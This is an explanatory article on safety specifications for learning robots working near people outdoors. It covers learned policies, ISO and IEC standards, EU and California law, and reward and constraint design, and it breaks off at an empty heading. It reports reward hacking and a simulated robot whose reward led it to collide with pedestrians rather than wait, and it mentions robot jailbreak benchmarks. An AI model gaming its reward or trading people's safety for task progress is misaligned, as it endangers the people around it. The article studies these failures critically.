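# Safety specifications for learning robots that work near people outdoors

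## What a learning field robot is and how it can cause harm

A field robot is a mobile robot that works outdoors or on a site not designed for robots, such as a farm, forest, building site or pavement. These robots carry fruit, pull weeds and deliver parcels, often within a few metres of people whose attention is elsewhere. Engineers used to write the controllers by hand, as rules and equations. Many newer robots run on a learned policy, which is a controller trained on data to map sensor readings to actions. The policy takes in camera images and wheel speeds and outputs steering and braking commands many times a second.

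Anyone who puts a learning field robot to work near people has to provide a safety specification, which states the limits on the robot's behaviour, their order of priority, and what the robot does when it cannot meet them. An inspector can compare a hand-written controller with its specification line by line, but cannot do this for a learned policy because of how it is trained.

### How training produces a policy

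Imitation learning trains a robot to copy a human operator. The operator drives the robot through the job while a computer records each observation *o* and the action *a* that the operator took. Training then adjusts the parameters of a neural network so that its output for each *o* is, on average over the recordings, as close as possible to *a*. This procedure includes no explicit rules about people or collisions. If the operator always slowed down for fruit pickers, the robot will probably slow down for pickers who look like those in the recordings. Small errors also compound. A robot that drifts slightly off the operator's path receives observations that are not in any recording, which makes its next action likely to be worse.

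Reinforcement learning trains a policy without an operator. The policy tries actions, usually in a simulator, and a reward function scores the results. Training changes the parameters to raise the expected total score, E[Σ γᵗrₜ], where rₜ is the reward at step *t* and γ, a number just below 1, makes later rewards count for less. The scoring is the weak point because a policy may collect reward in a way its designers never intended, a problem called reward hacking. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attempts to give learned robots a mathematical basis, concludes that neither rewards nor demonstrations have so far made policies trustworthy. It attributes some of the trouble to reward hacking and some to overfitting, in which an imitating network can fit its examples so closely that it copes badly with anything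 else.

A vision-language-action model is a large neural network that turns camera images and an instruction in ordinary language into robot movements. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (Gemini Robotics Team, Google DeepMind, 2025) describes one trained on recordings from three quite different robots, including a humanoid, and on text, images and video from the internet. This mixture let a robot carry out tasks for which the team had collected training data only on another robot. In the complete system, a second model breaks a long job into steps and judges when each step has succeeded, while the vision-language-action model turns the current step into motion.

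### Why the code does not reveal the behaviour

An engineer can read a hand-written controller, find the line that stops the robot when something comes closer than two metres, and work out what happens at 2.1 metres. A learned policy has no such line, because its code is a short routine that multiplies and adds numbers, and its behaviour depends on the parameters. There may be billions of these, and no single one represents "stop for people". Manganaris and colleagues describe such networks as hard to interpret, vulnerable to inputs crafted to mislead them, and poor at handling situations unlike their training. The last problem is usually called distribution shift, which means a difference between the conditions in which a system was trained or tested and those it now meets.

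Researchers have tried to make the inner workings of these robots easier to understand. The Gemini Robotics Team had its model write out its next steps in plain language before the robot moved, and reports that people can use these notes to inspect the robot's plans and predict what it will do. The notes would help someone investigating a near miss. They are weaker as evidence of safety, because the same network produces both the notes and the movement, and nothing ensures that the two agree.

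Developers therefore have to test these robots, but the tests cover only the scenes that somebody thought of. The team sorts new scenes by what has changed: the look of the place (background, lighting, stray objects), the wording of the instruction, the movement required, or the whole task and environment at once. Its model did better than its predecessors on all four. But over 90% of the test episodes during development took place in simulation. The team had matched the simulator to reality closely enough that it ranked models in much the same order as tests on real robots did. That ranking is enough to choose the better of two versions, but not to estimate how often that version would run into somebody in a field.

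### A workplace without a fence

The traditional way to protect people from a dangerous machine is to put it in a cage. Layne (2023), in *Robot‐related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, notes that older industrial robots worked mainly in cells, isolated from people. A robotics engineer would call such a place structured because the floor is flat, the lighting is constant, and everyone who enters is trained and is supposed to switch off the power first.

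Hardly any of this holds outdoors. There is no fence, or a public footpath runs through the fenced area. Passers-by have had no training and may not know that the machine has no driver. Foliage, parked vehicles and piles of soil hide people until they are close. Rain changes the grip of the wheels within minutes, and low sun can blind a camera that worked well at noon. By August the vegetation no longer looks as it did when the robot's designers photographed it in April. In a field, these changes tend to happen together.

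An invented orchard cart, with illustrative values throughout, serves as an example. It carries crates of fruit from the pickers to the end of the row at a top speed of 1.5 m/s, a brisk walking pace. Its reaction time, from a person entering the sensors' view to the brakes taking hold, is 0.5 s. The brakes then decelerate it at 1.5 m/s² on dry ground and 0.75 m/s² on wet grass, so braking from top speed takes one second on dry ground and two on wet grass. The cart drives 200 rows a day. Pickers work around it, some on ladders and some crouching between the trees, and visitors wander in from the farm shop.

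### Hazard, harm, risk and constraint

A hazard is a possible source of harm, and harm is the injury or damage. The moving cart is a hazard, and so is the gap between its wheel and its frame. A picker's broken ankle is a harm. Risk combines the severity of a harm with its probability, so a frequent bruise and a very rare death can both call for attention. Analysts often grade severity on a numbered scale. *A new integrated hybrid technique for risk assessment in human-robot collaboration* uses a scale that starts at 1 for contact that only startles. Cuts and bruises that need treatment score 4, crushing or deep cuts without lasting effects score 5 to 6, and fractures score higher.

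A constraint is a condition that the robot must meet even when doing so hinders the task. A penalty only lowers the robot's score, so the behavior with the best score may still incur it. Suppose the cart's reward function gives 10 points for finishing a row, and subtracts half a point for every second spent and 3 points for squeezing past a picker. If the picker will need ten seconds to move aside, waiting loses 5 points and squeezing past loses 3, so the policy with the best score squeezes past. Raising the penalty to 6 makes waiting the better choice in this case, but not when the picker needs fifteen seconds, because waiting then loses 7.5 points. A constraint would rule out squeezing past however long the wait.

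One can write constraints in a formal language. Signal temporal logic, which Manganaris and colleagues explain in their survey, builds statements out of measurable quantities and thresholds, using the operators □ ("always") and ◇ ("at some point"), each with a time window where needed. For the cart, a constraint might be

□ (person within 3 m ⇒ ◇[0, 3 s] cart at standstill)

that is, at every moment, if a person is within 3 m, the cart comes to a halt at some point in the next three seconds. The figures only show the form. The logic also yields a number for how far a recorded run satisfied or broke the rule, so an engineer can tell a comfortable pass from a narrow one. What the formula cannot supply is the truth of "person within 3 m". In the textbook model the true statements about each state come as given. On the cart they come from a detector, very likely a learned one, looking through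 leaves. A cart could comply perfectly with the rule as its own software evaluates it and still run over somebody the detector missed.

For this reason, designers do not leave safety to the task policy alone. In a common arrangement, the task policy proposes each action and a shield checks it, replacing it if it is unsafe. For example, if the policy proposes "continue at 1.5 m/s" while a picker stands in the way, the shield substitutes braking. A runtime monitor watches the robot in operation and raises an alarm when behaviour or assumptions go wrong, for instance when the sun has washed out the camera image and the shield can no longer rely on the detector. The alarm triggers a failsafe manoeuvre, a prepared action (usually braking) that brings the robot to a state judged safe. The last layer is the emergency stop, a button or contact bumper that halts the drive without relying on any learned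 component. Safety standards govern how reliable such stopping functions must be.

### What a 96% success rate leaves out

Learning robots have quickly become capable. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Carolina Parada, 10 November 2026) introduced Google DeepMind's most capable vision-language-action model so far. In a proof of concept on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany, humanoid robots running Google DeepMind's models picked metal brackets out of loose bins and packed them into containers in the order the line required, with 96% success. Results on other tasks varied widely. *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 智东西, lists success rates of 93% for closing the lid of a toolbox, 75% for taking down a hanging mug and 52% for sweeping rubbish into a dustpan. The earlier model's rates were 0%, 29% and 0%, respectively.

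The 96% success rate does not measure safety, even in the car plants, because a robot can complete its task and still hurt someone. A cart that clips a picker's heel and rolls on to the end of the row counts as a success, while one that stops in front of a child and fails to deliver its crate counts as a failure even though it harmed nobody. *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, also notes that Google DeepMind did not disclose how many trials the figure was based on or how long they lasted. More trials would still measure success rather than safety.

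Injuries are also much rarer than ordinary failures. Suppose the orchard cart completes 96% of its rows. At 200 rows a day, it fails eight times daily, and after a week the farmer knows the failure rate fairly well. Suppose it also injures someone once in every 50,000 rows, or about once every 250 working days. There are then 2,000 ordinary failures for each injury, and a trial of 1,000 rows would pass without any injury 98% of the time. Few farmers would accept a machine that injures someone every year, but its success rate would look the same as that of a machine that never injures anyone.

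Google DeepMind published a "resistance" figure of 99.5% for a model called Gemini 4 Argon. According to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance* (2026), the figure concerns jailbreaks, which are instructions that disguise an unsafe request as a routine one, and Argon is the simulation engine that helped to develop the new robot model. Resistance to bad instructions matters for a robot that takes orders in plain language, but it is irrelevant when a picker steps out from behind a tree without giving any instruction.

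### What official accident records show

Accident records are a better guide, at least for factory robots. Three American studies separate fixed robots from mobile ones. Layne searched the national census of fatal work injuries. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (Sanders and colleagues, 2024) used severe injury reports from OSHA, the federal workplace safety agency. *Robot‐Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (Suresh, Konda and colleagues, 2026) used claims from a state insurer that covers about two thirds of Ohio's workers.

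| Study | Cases | Fixed robots | Mobile robots | Undetermined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layne | 41 deaths, US, 1992–2017 | 34 | 7 | 0 |
| Sanders and colleagues | 77 severe accidents, US, 2015–2022 | 54 | 23 | 0 |
| Suresh and colleagues | 1,076 claims, Ohio, 2001–2020 | 937 | 64 | 75 |

These counts do not show that mobile robots are safer, because they do not account for the number of robots at work or the hours people spent near them. The two kinds of robot injure people differently. In the severe accidents, fixed robots mostly amputated fingers and broke bones in the head and torso, while mobile robots mostly broke legs and feet. The Ohio claims also support the point about rare events, since six cases of permanent total disability, 0.6% of the claims, made up 49% of the cost.

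The circumstances of the deaths apply to orchards more readily than the counts do. Of Layne's 41 cases, 24 mention maintenance, and where the record describes the work, it was usually clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or finding a fault. In a separate investigation that Layne recounts, a worker was removing debris from a driverless forklift when it restarted and crushed him. An orchard cart will collect twigs in its wheels and mud on its cameras every day, and somebody will bend down to remove them. A specification that covers only people in the cart's path would miss this cleaning work, which may be when the cart is most dangerous.

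Accident records contain very little about outdoor robots. Suresh and colleagues noted whether each robot stood in a cage and whether its power was on, but not whether it was indoors or outdoors. The closest substitute is the industry, and five of their claims came from agriculture, forestry and fishing and fifteen from construction. *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* counts 369 accidents to robot operators in Korea between 2009 and 2019, with 355 in manufacturing, 14 in services and construction, and none in farming. So few robots worked on farms in those years that these low numbers don't show that farm robots are safe.

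The way officials collect the data widens the gap. The American death census has no injury code for robots, so Layne had to search the written descriptions for words such as "robot" and "driverless", and this search would have missed a report that called the machine a tractor. CDC's *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations* describes investigators in Washington State also relying on keyword searches, and notes that a standard classification of robot injuries would help. According to *Severe Work-Related Injuries in the Oil and Gas Extraction Industry*, the OSHA reports contain employers' accounts of amputations, lost eyes and hospital admissions from 32 of 54 states and territories. All three American sources record injuries to people at work, so one of them might include an accident in which the orchard cart broke a picker's leg, but none would include the same injury to a visitor.

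## Which safety standards and laws apply outdoors

Laws bind anyone who sells or uses a field robot. Standards, which are normally voluntary, are technical documents agreed by committees of manufacturers, safety bodies and others, often through the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). In Europe, if a machine meets a harmonised standard, meaning one the European Union (EU) has listed in its Official Journal, the authorities presume that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. A manufacturer who chooses another solution has to show in the technical file that the machine satisfies the law.

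Machinery standards come in three types. Type A standards set out basic concepts for all machines, and type B standards cover one aspect of safety, or one kind of safeguard, across many machines. Type C standards give detailed requirements for one kind of machine and take precedence where they conflict with the others, so specification writers look for one of these first. Several type C standards could apply to the orchard cart, but none fits it well.

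### The standard for industrial robots

The best-known candidate is ISO 10218, a type C standard for industrial robots, which in practice means arms working in factories. Part 1 is for robot manufacturers, and Part 2 is for companies that build the robots into working installations. ISO published new editions of both parts in 2025, and *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) compares them with the 2011 editions. The 2011 text did not cover cobots, which are arms designed to share a workspace with people. In 2016, ISO added a separate technical specification for them, ISO/TS 15066, which set limits on speed, force and pressure when a robot works close to a person or touches one. The new Part 2 includes much of this material.

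The new edition also defines a "collaborative application", which shifts the focus from the robot arm to its task. An arm that can bump into people without hurting them is still dangerous when it holds a pruning knife. Part 1 now also divides robots into two classes. A Class I robot has a manipulator of at most 10 kg that exerts no more than 50 N and moves no faster than 0.25 m/s. Every other robot belongs to Class II and needs more reliable safety functions, which are machine functions whose failure would immediately raise the risk.

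The exclusions in ISO 10218 rule out most field robots. According to ISO (2025), Part 2 does not cover service robots that the public can approach, consumer products, or machines that lift or transport people. It also excludes hazards from extreme climates beyond the manufacturer's specifications, from underground use, and from access by the public or by adults who are not at work. When an arm is mounted on a mobile platform or a driverless truck, the standard does not cover the hazards of mobility. If the farmer fitted the cart with a picking arm, ISO 10218 would still help with the arm's movements, but not with the cart driving over somebody's foot. The standard also does not address the hazards that visitors from the farm shop would raise.

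### Standards for machines that drive themselves

Farm machinery has its own series, ISO 18497, whose four parts replaced a single 2018 standard. Part 1 covers design principles and vocabulary, Part 2 obstacle protection, Part 3 the zones in which a machine may operate autonomously, and Part 4 verification and validation. ISO (2024) presents Part 1 as a type B standard, with clauses on start-up, lights and audible alarms, obstacle protection, operating zones, monitoring, and faults. The committee chose not to adopt the six levels of automation used for cars because it reasoned that farm machines and their functions vary too much for a level of automation to determine what protection a machine needs. It left the detail to later type C standards for particular machines. Part 1 therefore leaves manufacturers to decide, for example, how far ahead an orchard cart must detect a crouching picker.

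ISO 3691-4, the standard for driverless industrial trucks, is closer to what the cart does, since it covers vehicles that carry loads among workers in warehouses and factories. It includes requirements for detecting people and preparing the zones where the trucks run. It does not address the additional hazards of public areas or severe conditions, and an orchard has both. ISO 17757 covers autonomous earth-moving and mining machines and the site systems that support them. It is typically used in mines where access controls keep people on foot away from driverless haul trucks, so it suits a quarry better than a small building site with several trades at work.

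Robots that balance themselves, such as two-legged and four-legged machines, will have a separate standard. ISO defines them as robots that need active control to stay upright and could become unstable without power. Switching off the drive, which machine safety normally assumes is safe, can make such a robot fall on someone. The draft standard, ISO/CD 25785-1, had reached stage 30.20 by June 2026, so the committee was reviewing a first full draft and publication was still several stages away. It applies only to workplaces that exclude or restrict the public. For mobile robots elsewhere, ISO points to other standards such as ISO 13482, which it wrote for personal care robots.

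| Standard | Scope | Status | Main gaps for a field robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218-1 and -2 | Industrial robots and their installations | Published 2025 | Hazards of driving, public access, extreme climates |
| ISO 18497-1 to -4 | Automated functions of farm machinery and tractors | Published 2024 | Detailed requirements for particular machines |
| ISO 3691-4 | Driverless industrial trucks | Second edition, 2023 | Public areas, severe conditions |
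| ISO 17757 | Autonomous earth-moving and mining machines | Second edition, 2019 | Farms, pavements |
| ISO/CD 25785-1 | Self-balancing robots on industrial sites | Committee draft, June 2026 | Sites open to the public, extreme climates |

For the cart, it is sensible to start from ISO 18497 and borrow from ISO 3691-4 where the farm standard is too general. Whoever writes the specification then has to justify each borrowed requirement, because a rule that works on a concrete floor may fail on wet grass.

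### How reliable a safety function must be

Two scales grade the reliability of safety functions. IEC 62061, from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), uses safety integrity levels (SIL), and ISO 13849-1 uses performance levels (PL). Hartmann and colleagues note that the 2025 edition of ISO 10218 refers to the current versions of both standards. Each level covers a range of average frequencies for dangerous failures, which are failures that leave the safety function unable to protect anyone. The last column of the table applies the upper limit of each range to a cart that runs 2,000 hours a year.

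| PL | SIL | Dangerous failures per hour | One failure at worst every |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | none | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 5 years |
| b | 1 | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 50 years |
| c | 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 167 years |
| d | 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 500 years |
| e | 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 5,000 years |

ISO 13849-1 has a chart for finding the performance level (PL) a safety function needs, based on whether the injury could be serious, whether people are often exposed, and whether they could avoid the harm. The cart could break a leg and pickers are near it all day, but it moves at walking pace and most of them could step aside, so the chart gives PL d. For people who cannot step aside, such as a picker on a ladder, it gives PL e.

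An engineer shows that ordinary hardware meets its required safety level by adding up the known failure rates of relays, sensors and valves, allowing for duplicated parts and self-tests. Conventional software has no such failure rate, so the standards prescribe how to develop it, with written requirements, reviews, and tests that trace back to those requirements.

Neither method works for a neural network that detects people. When the network overlooks a crouching picker in low sun, no component has broken, so the hardware calculation does not count the failure. The software method checks code against a written requirement, and nobody can write one that specifies what a person looks like through leaves.

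Measured error rates don't help either, because they are far outside the bands. Suppose the cart meets 50 pickers an hour and its detector misses one encounter in a thousand, a respectable result for a vision system. That makes 0.05 misses an hour, or 50,000 times the upper limit for PL d. Many of those misses would hurt nobody, but the bands are defined by failures of the function, whether or not anyone is injured. Even a much better detector would take too long to verify by testing. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below one failure per million hours requires about three million hours without a failure, or 1,500 years for one cart. The test conditions would also have to resemble the cart's real work, and retraining the network would put the result in doubt.

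Designers often avoid the problem by keeping the network out of the safety function. A laser scanner with a PL d rating stops the cart for anything inside a set distance, and the network only plans the route. This works well in a warehouse, but in an orchard the scanner also stops the cart for branches and tall grass, so designers face pressure to let a learned detector decide which obstacles matter. If that detector can prevent a stop, a network is again part of the safety function.

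ISO and IEC's technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469 (January 2024) sorts AI technology into three classes: technology that existing functional safety standards can handle, technology that needs additional measures, and technology for which no known measures are sufficient. The report sets no requirements, so nobody can certify a robot against it. In 2025 the two organisations were still drafting a successor with requirements, ISO/IEC TS 22440. Harmonised European standards on AI for machinery were also not yet available in August 2026, according to *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, an article by EUROGIP, a French organisation that follows occupational risks in Europe.

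### What European law requires from January 2027

The main European law for field robots is *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation. It replaces a 2006 directive and applies from 20 January 2027. Some older documents give 14 January, a miscalculation that the EU corrected within days of publication, as IBF Solutions' *Amendments for the new Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* explains. According to *The new Machinery Regulation is published*, from CEMA, the association of European farm machinery makers, there are no transitional provisions between the two laws. A cart must therefore satisfy whichever law applies on the day it reaches the market. Carts already on the market when the regulation takes over can stay on sale.

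The regulation does not apply to tractors that come under the EU's separate approval rules for farm vehicles, though it does apply to machinery mounted on them. It would normally cover a purpose-built orchard cart. Several of the safety requirements in Annex III directly concern autonomous mobile machinery. Such a machine must work inside an enclosed zone with guards or protective devices, or carry devices that detect people, domestic animals and other obstacles nearby, or both if the risk assessment calls for it. The cart depends on detection because pickers work on every side of it. It must also be able to brake safely under all the load, speed, ground and gradient conditions that the manufacturer allows. If those conditions include wet grass, the relevant stopping time is the two seconds the cart needs there.

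A human supervisor must be able to receive information from the machine remotely and to see its movement and working area, directly or indirectly. The supervisor may only stop the machine, start it, or move it to a safe position remotely. The machine must not be able to operate when the supervisory function is inactive, which could mean frequent stops on a farm with poor mobile coverage. It must perform its safety functions by itself even when the supervisor gives it orders.

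Other requirements restrict what learning may change. The manufacturer sets the limits of the safety functions during the risk assessment. After that, neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, including while the machine is learning. The control system must keep the machine within its defined task and movement space. If the safety system is software-based, the machine must be able to record data on safety-related decisions, and the data must be kept for a year in case an authority asks for them.

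European Union rules also cover cleaning and unblocking, during which many people have been killed by robots. The machine must not start unexpectedly, people must be able to service it at a standstill, and it must have a way to cut off all energy, with a lock if reconnection could endanger someone. A cart in automatic mode may restart by itself after a stoppage only if this creates no hazard. A specification should therefore require a deliberate restart after anyone has reached under the cart.

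### Whether a frozen model counts as self-evolving

Most manufacturers can check their own machines against the EU regulation, but an independent assessment body must examine safety functions that rely on machine learning with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". This applies to safety components sold separately and to systems built into a machine, though for built-in systems the outside assessment covers only the learning system. The cart's task policy does not trigger the requirement as long as it has no safety function, but a learned person detector that decides when the brakes engage might trigger it.

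The uncertainty arises because the European Union's *Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council on machinery* (2023) does not define self-evolving behaviour, and most robots do not learn at work. Their makers train the network, freeze its parameters and then install it. On the narrow reading, a frozen network does not count as self-evolving. This reading relies on the preamble, which exempts "software incapable of learning or evolving" that merely executes certain automated functions, since a frozen network cannot learn. Annex III also refers to an "intended evolution" of behaviour during the machine's life, which suggests that the legislators had changes after the sale in mind.

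Intertek's *Embracing a safety-first approach that addresses the inherent complexities of AI systems* (2025) defends the broad reading, under which a frozen network's behaviour still evolved from data and is just as unpredictable. The paper expressly includes reinforcement learning policies frozen after training. Intertek sells testing and certification, so it would gain from this reading, but the preamble gives the reading some support. The European Union justifies outside assessment by the data dependency, opacity, autonomy and connectivity of these systems, and freezing a network does not make it less opaque or less dependent on its training data. The exemption also covers software "programmed only to execute certain automated functions", a description that fits poorly with a detector trained on a million photographs.

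The regulation's wording favours the narrow reading, but the reasons it gives support the broad one. The law does not yet apply, so no court can have settled the question. A manufacturer who relies on the narrow reading risks having to withdraw a product, so it would be prudent to ask an assessment body before fixing the design. The dispute matters less to a supplier who sells the detector separately, because that supplier will probably need an outside assessor under either reading. Devices for detecting people are on another list in the regulation, whether or not they learn, and their makers can avoid an outside assessor only by following harmonised standards that cover the relevant requirements. No such standards are available yet for AI.

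### What moved out of the AI Act

Until July 2026, both the Machinery Regulation and the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, covered robots with a learned safety function. The European Union then adopted Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July. It moves machinery from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's first annex, so the Act's detailed obligations for high-risk systems no longer apply directly to AI in machinery.

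The European Commission must restore these obligations through delegated acts, a form of secondary legislation, that add equivalent requirements to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation. The acts must reflect the AI Act's rules on matters such as risk management, training data, human oversight, accuracy, logging and the reporting of serious incidents, and they must apply by 2 August 2028. The AI Act's own rules for AI in regulated products start on the same date, so machinery should not become subject to such requirements later than other products. EUROGIP cautions that the effect will depend on what the delegated acts contain. Until standards on AI exist under the Machinery Regulation, manufacturers may use the harmonised standards for the AI Act to support a presumption of conformity.

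The AI Act classes a safety component as high-risk only if the product that contains it requires third-party assessment. If a frozen detector does not count as self-evolving, its manufacturer may avoid both third-party assessment and the new requirements of 2028.

### The United States and California's rule on driverless tractors

American federal law contains much less. In April 2022, staff of California's Cal/OSHA Standards Board found that federal regulations did not specifically address autonomous farm equipment. The newest federal initiative is a request for information from NIOSH, the government's research institute for occupational safety, which cannot make binding rules. According to Occupational Health & Safety's *NIOSH Asks for Input on Keeping Workers Safe Around Humanoid Robots* (2026), NIOSH asks eight questions in its notice of 23 November, including which hazards deserve most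 attention, which tests would show how safe the robots are in realistic conditions, and which controls should have priority. NIOSH is accepting comments until 22 February 2027. The notice concerns humanoid robots, so it is unlikely to clarify much about wheeled carts.

Section 3441(b) of California's safety orders requires self-propelled farm equipment in motion to "have an operator stationed at the vehicular controls". According to Agri-Pulse's *Cal/OSHA's plan for driverless tractors meets stiff pushback*, the state wrote the rule in the 1970s to stop tractors from rolling over and drivers from jumping off. Cal/OSHA, the state's workplace safety agency, maintains that the rule also applies to self-driving machines. Farm equipment on private land can't operate under the state's autonomous vehicle rules instead, because those rules govern public roads.

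The Mendocino Voice reported in mid-2026 that the Standards Board had denied two petitions to change the rule. The board denied the first, made in 2019, after Cal/OSHA found a "dearth of empirical study" on the safety of autonomous equipment. The head of the tractor maker Monarch made the second in December 2021. That petition lost by three votes to four, according to Precision Farming Dealer's *Monarch Tractor's Petition for Updated Autonomous Tractor Regulations Denied*, although Monarch kept a temporary variance that let it gather data. A later Cal/OSHA memo allows driverless machines only where no workers are in the danger zone, which Agri-Pulse describes as essentially limiting them to empty fields.

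An advisory committee is studying whether to allow autonomous machines while workers are present, but Cal-OSHA Reporter's *Cal/OSHA Advisory Committees* lists the date of its next meeting as to be determined. Labour organisations oppose the change on safety grounds, but Cal-OSHA Reporter's *Cal/OSHA Considering Autonomous Equipment for Agriculture* argues that having fewer people in the fields would reduce injuries, including those from heat. That argument may hold for tractors, but it barely applies to the orchard cart, which is useful only while pickers are around it. The EU would permit this cart if its detection and other safeguards were adequate, whereas in California it would break the rule unless somebody stood at the controls.

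### How the rules treat property and animals

The rules define harm differently, and the definition determines what a risk assessment has to count. ISO/IEC Guide 51, which committees use when they write safety standards, includes damage to property and the environment. ISO 12100, the basic standard for machinery, limits harm to physical injury and damage to health. ISO 18497-1 also focuses on injury to operators and bystanders. California's rule covers workplace safety, so it protects people working on the farm but not the farmer's dog or trees.

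The European Union's Machinery Regulation is less consistent. It aims to protect people and, "where appropriate", domestic animals and property, but Annex III defines hazard and risk in terms of injury or damage to health, which gives property no clear place in the required risk assessment. Domestic animals are covered more clearly, because the detection requirement for autonomous machines explicitly mentions them, and the preamble includes farm animals in the term. The cart's sensors must therefore be able to detect a sheepdog or a grazing ewe. A hare or a nesting bird counts only as an obstacle, and only if hitting it could endanger people, domestic animals or the safe operation of the machine. The regulation's specific environmental requirements apply to machines that spray pesticides.

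The AI Act, as amended by the European Union in 2026, defines a safety component as one that protects the health and safety of persons or property, or whose failure endangers them. It does not mention animals. Software that only keeps the cart from crushing irrigation pipes could meet this definition but fall outside the Machinery Regulation's definition of risk. The delegated acts may have to reconcile the two. Until they do, a manufacturer who wants the cart to avoid harming pipes, young trees and hares has to add those limits to the specification on its own initiative.

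## Ranking people, property and the task

The manufacturer of the orchard cart has to decide how many crates of fruit may arrive late to prevent one bruise to a picker, and whether the cart should hit an irrigation pipe to avoid a sheepdog, because the applicable laws and standards do not specify either. Leaving a harm out of the reward function is also a decision, because training then gives that harm no weight.

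A workable specification sets different rules for different harms. The robot must give up as much work as it takes to bring the risk of serious injury to people below a fixed limit. Below that limit, it must keep reducing the risk unless the lost work would be grossly disproportionate to the safety gained. Animals and irreplaceable things have separate limits, which rank below the limit for people. The specification puts a price on repairable damage, which the robot may weigh against the task.

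### Weighted penalties

The simplest way to trade harm against work is to put both into one score:

R = r − Σ wᵢcᵢ

Here *r* is the reward for the task, cᵢ measures the harm of kind *i*, and the weight wᵢ sets how much task reward offsets one unit of that harm. The cart that squeezed past a picker because waiting lost more points had a score of this form.

*A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner, 2024) covers such scores for self-driving cars. The simplest ones subtract a fixed amount for any collision, so a scrape at low speed gets the same penalty as hitting a pedestrian at high speed. Some designers set a higher penalty for hitting people than for hitting objects. Others make the penalty grow with speed, for example −x(v² + 0.5), where *v* is the speed and *x* a constant. With this formula, the penalty for a collision at the cart's top speed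 of 1.5 m/s is 3.7 times the penalty at 0.5 m/s.

A reward that measures harm better can still give it the wrong weight. Many of the reviewed rewards subtract points for standing still or for every time step, so a car stuck behind a fixed obstacle may, like the cart, score better by not waiting.

Something similar probably happened to a service robot that learned to cross simulated crowds. *TASC* (2026) reports that the robot rarely ran out of time, but its collision rate with ten pedestrians was 17.4%. The reward favoured forward motion and penalised running out of time as heavily as a collision. The simulated pedestrians also walked into the robot when it stood still, so it gained little by waiting. The developers consider these incentives the most likely cause. They recommend using an explicit constraint instead of a reward weight, and simulating pedestrians who make way as real ones do.

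### The indifference test

A list of weights does not tell a reader how much danger it permits. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, devised two tests that do. They imagine a car that crashes halfway to its destination, a car that never leaves its parking space, and a car that arrives. Nearly everyone would call the crash the worst outcome and the arrival the best. One test simply checks whether the total reward, *G*, is lower for the crash than for staying parked. The other, the indifference test, finds the probability of arriving, *p*, at which setting off scores exactly as well as staying parked:

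G(parked) = p·G(arrives) + (1 − p)·G(crashes)

Driving scores better than parking if the car's probability of arriving is above the break-even value p. At break-even, the car makes p/(1 − p) successful trips per crash.

Knox and colleagues studied ten published driving rewards in detail, and nine of them allowed the calculation. Seven of the nine scored the crash above staying parked. The other two ranked the outcomes correctly, but even under the strictest reward, a car could crash 2,000 times as often as a drunk driver aged 16 or 17 and still score better than if it stayed parked. One of the rewards came from a racing video game, to which road safety standards do not apply. The figures for human drivers are also rough, though a factor of 2,000 leaves plenty of room for error.

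These trade-offs probably went uncorrected because nobody calculated them. All eight research teams that described their method to Knox and colleagues had adjusted the reward by trial and error until they were satisfied with the trained behaviour.

Suppose the orchard cart earns +1 for each finished row, −1,000 for striking a person, and nothing while parked. The penalty looks severe. The test gives

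0 = p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−1,000)

so p/(1 − p) = 1,000. Working scores better than parking as long as the cart finishes more than 1,000 rows for each person it strikes. At 200 rows a day, that is one person every five days, or fifty in a working year of 250 days.

Training would not necessarily produce such a cart, since fewer strikes always mean a higher score. But the same exchange rate between rows and strikes applies to every smaller choice. A shortcut that saves enough time for one more row raises the expected score as long as the chance of hitting a picker is below one in a thousand.

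The obvious remedy is a much larger penalty. An untrained policy crashes so often that a realistic penalty might teach it never to move, so Knox and colleagues suggest starting from a policy that already drives well, or raising the penalty to its true value as the driving improves. The rarity of strikes is harder to deal with. Even a long simulation may contain none, and then the penalty has no effect on training, however large it is.

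### Limits on expected harm

A designer can cap a harm instead of pricing it. The usual mathematical model is the constrained Markov decision process, in which training looks for the policy π that solves

maximise E[Σ γᵗrₜ] subject to E[Σ γᵗcᵢ,ₜ] ≤ bᵢ for every harm *i*

where cᵢ,ₜ is the harm of kind *i* at step *t* and bᵢ is its limit. People who know nothing about machine learning can discuss a limit such as "one strike in so many rows". They would struggle to discuss a weight.

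Many learning algorithms handle such limits by turning them back into a score, with adjustable weights called Lagrange multipliers:

min over λ ≥ 0 of max over π of { E[Σ γᵗrₜ] − Σ λᵢ(E[Σ γᵗcᵢ,ₜ] − bᵢ) }

Training alternates between two steps. The first improves the policy for the current values of λ. The second raises λᵢ if harm *i* exceeds its limit and otherwise lowers it, though never below zero. Each λᵢ is again the penalty per unit of harm *i*, but it now follows from the limit instead of a designer's guess.

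A robot may have to meet several limits at once. *Navigating the Proximity-Safety Balance* (2026) describes a robot that follows one person through a crowd and must stay close to that person without crowding anyone else. Its developers gave each requirement its own cost function and threshold. A physical robot completed 7 of 10 test runs. It failed when its sensors missed or misplaced obstacles, and when the person it was following walked faster than it could drive.

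### A robot trained under constraints

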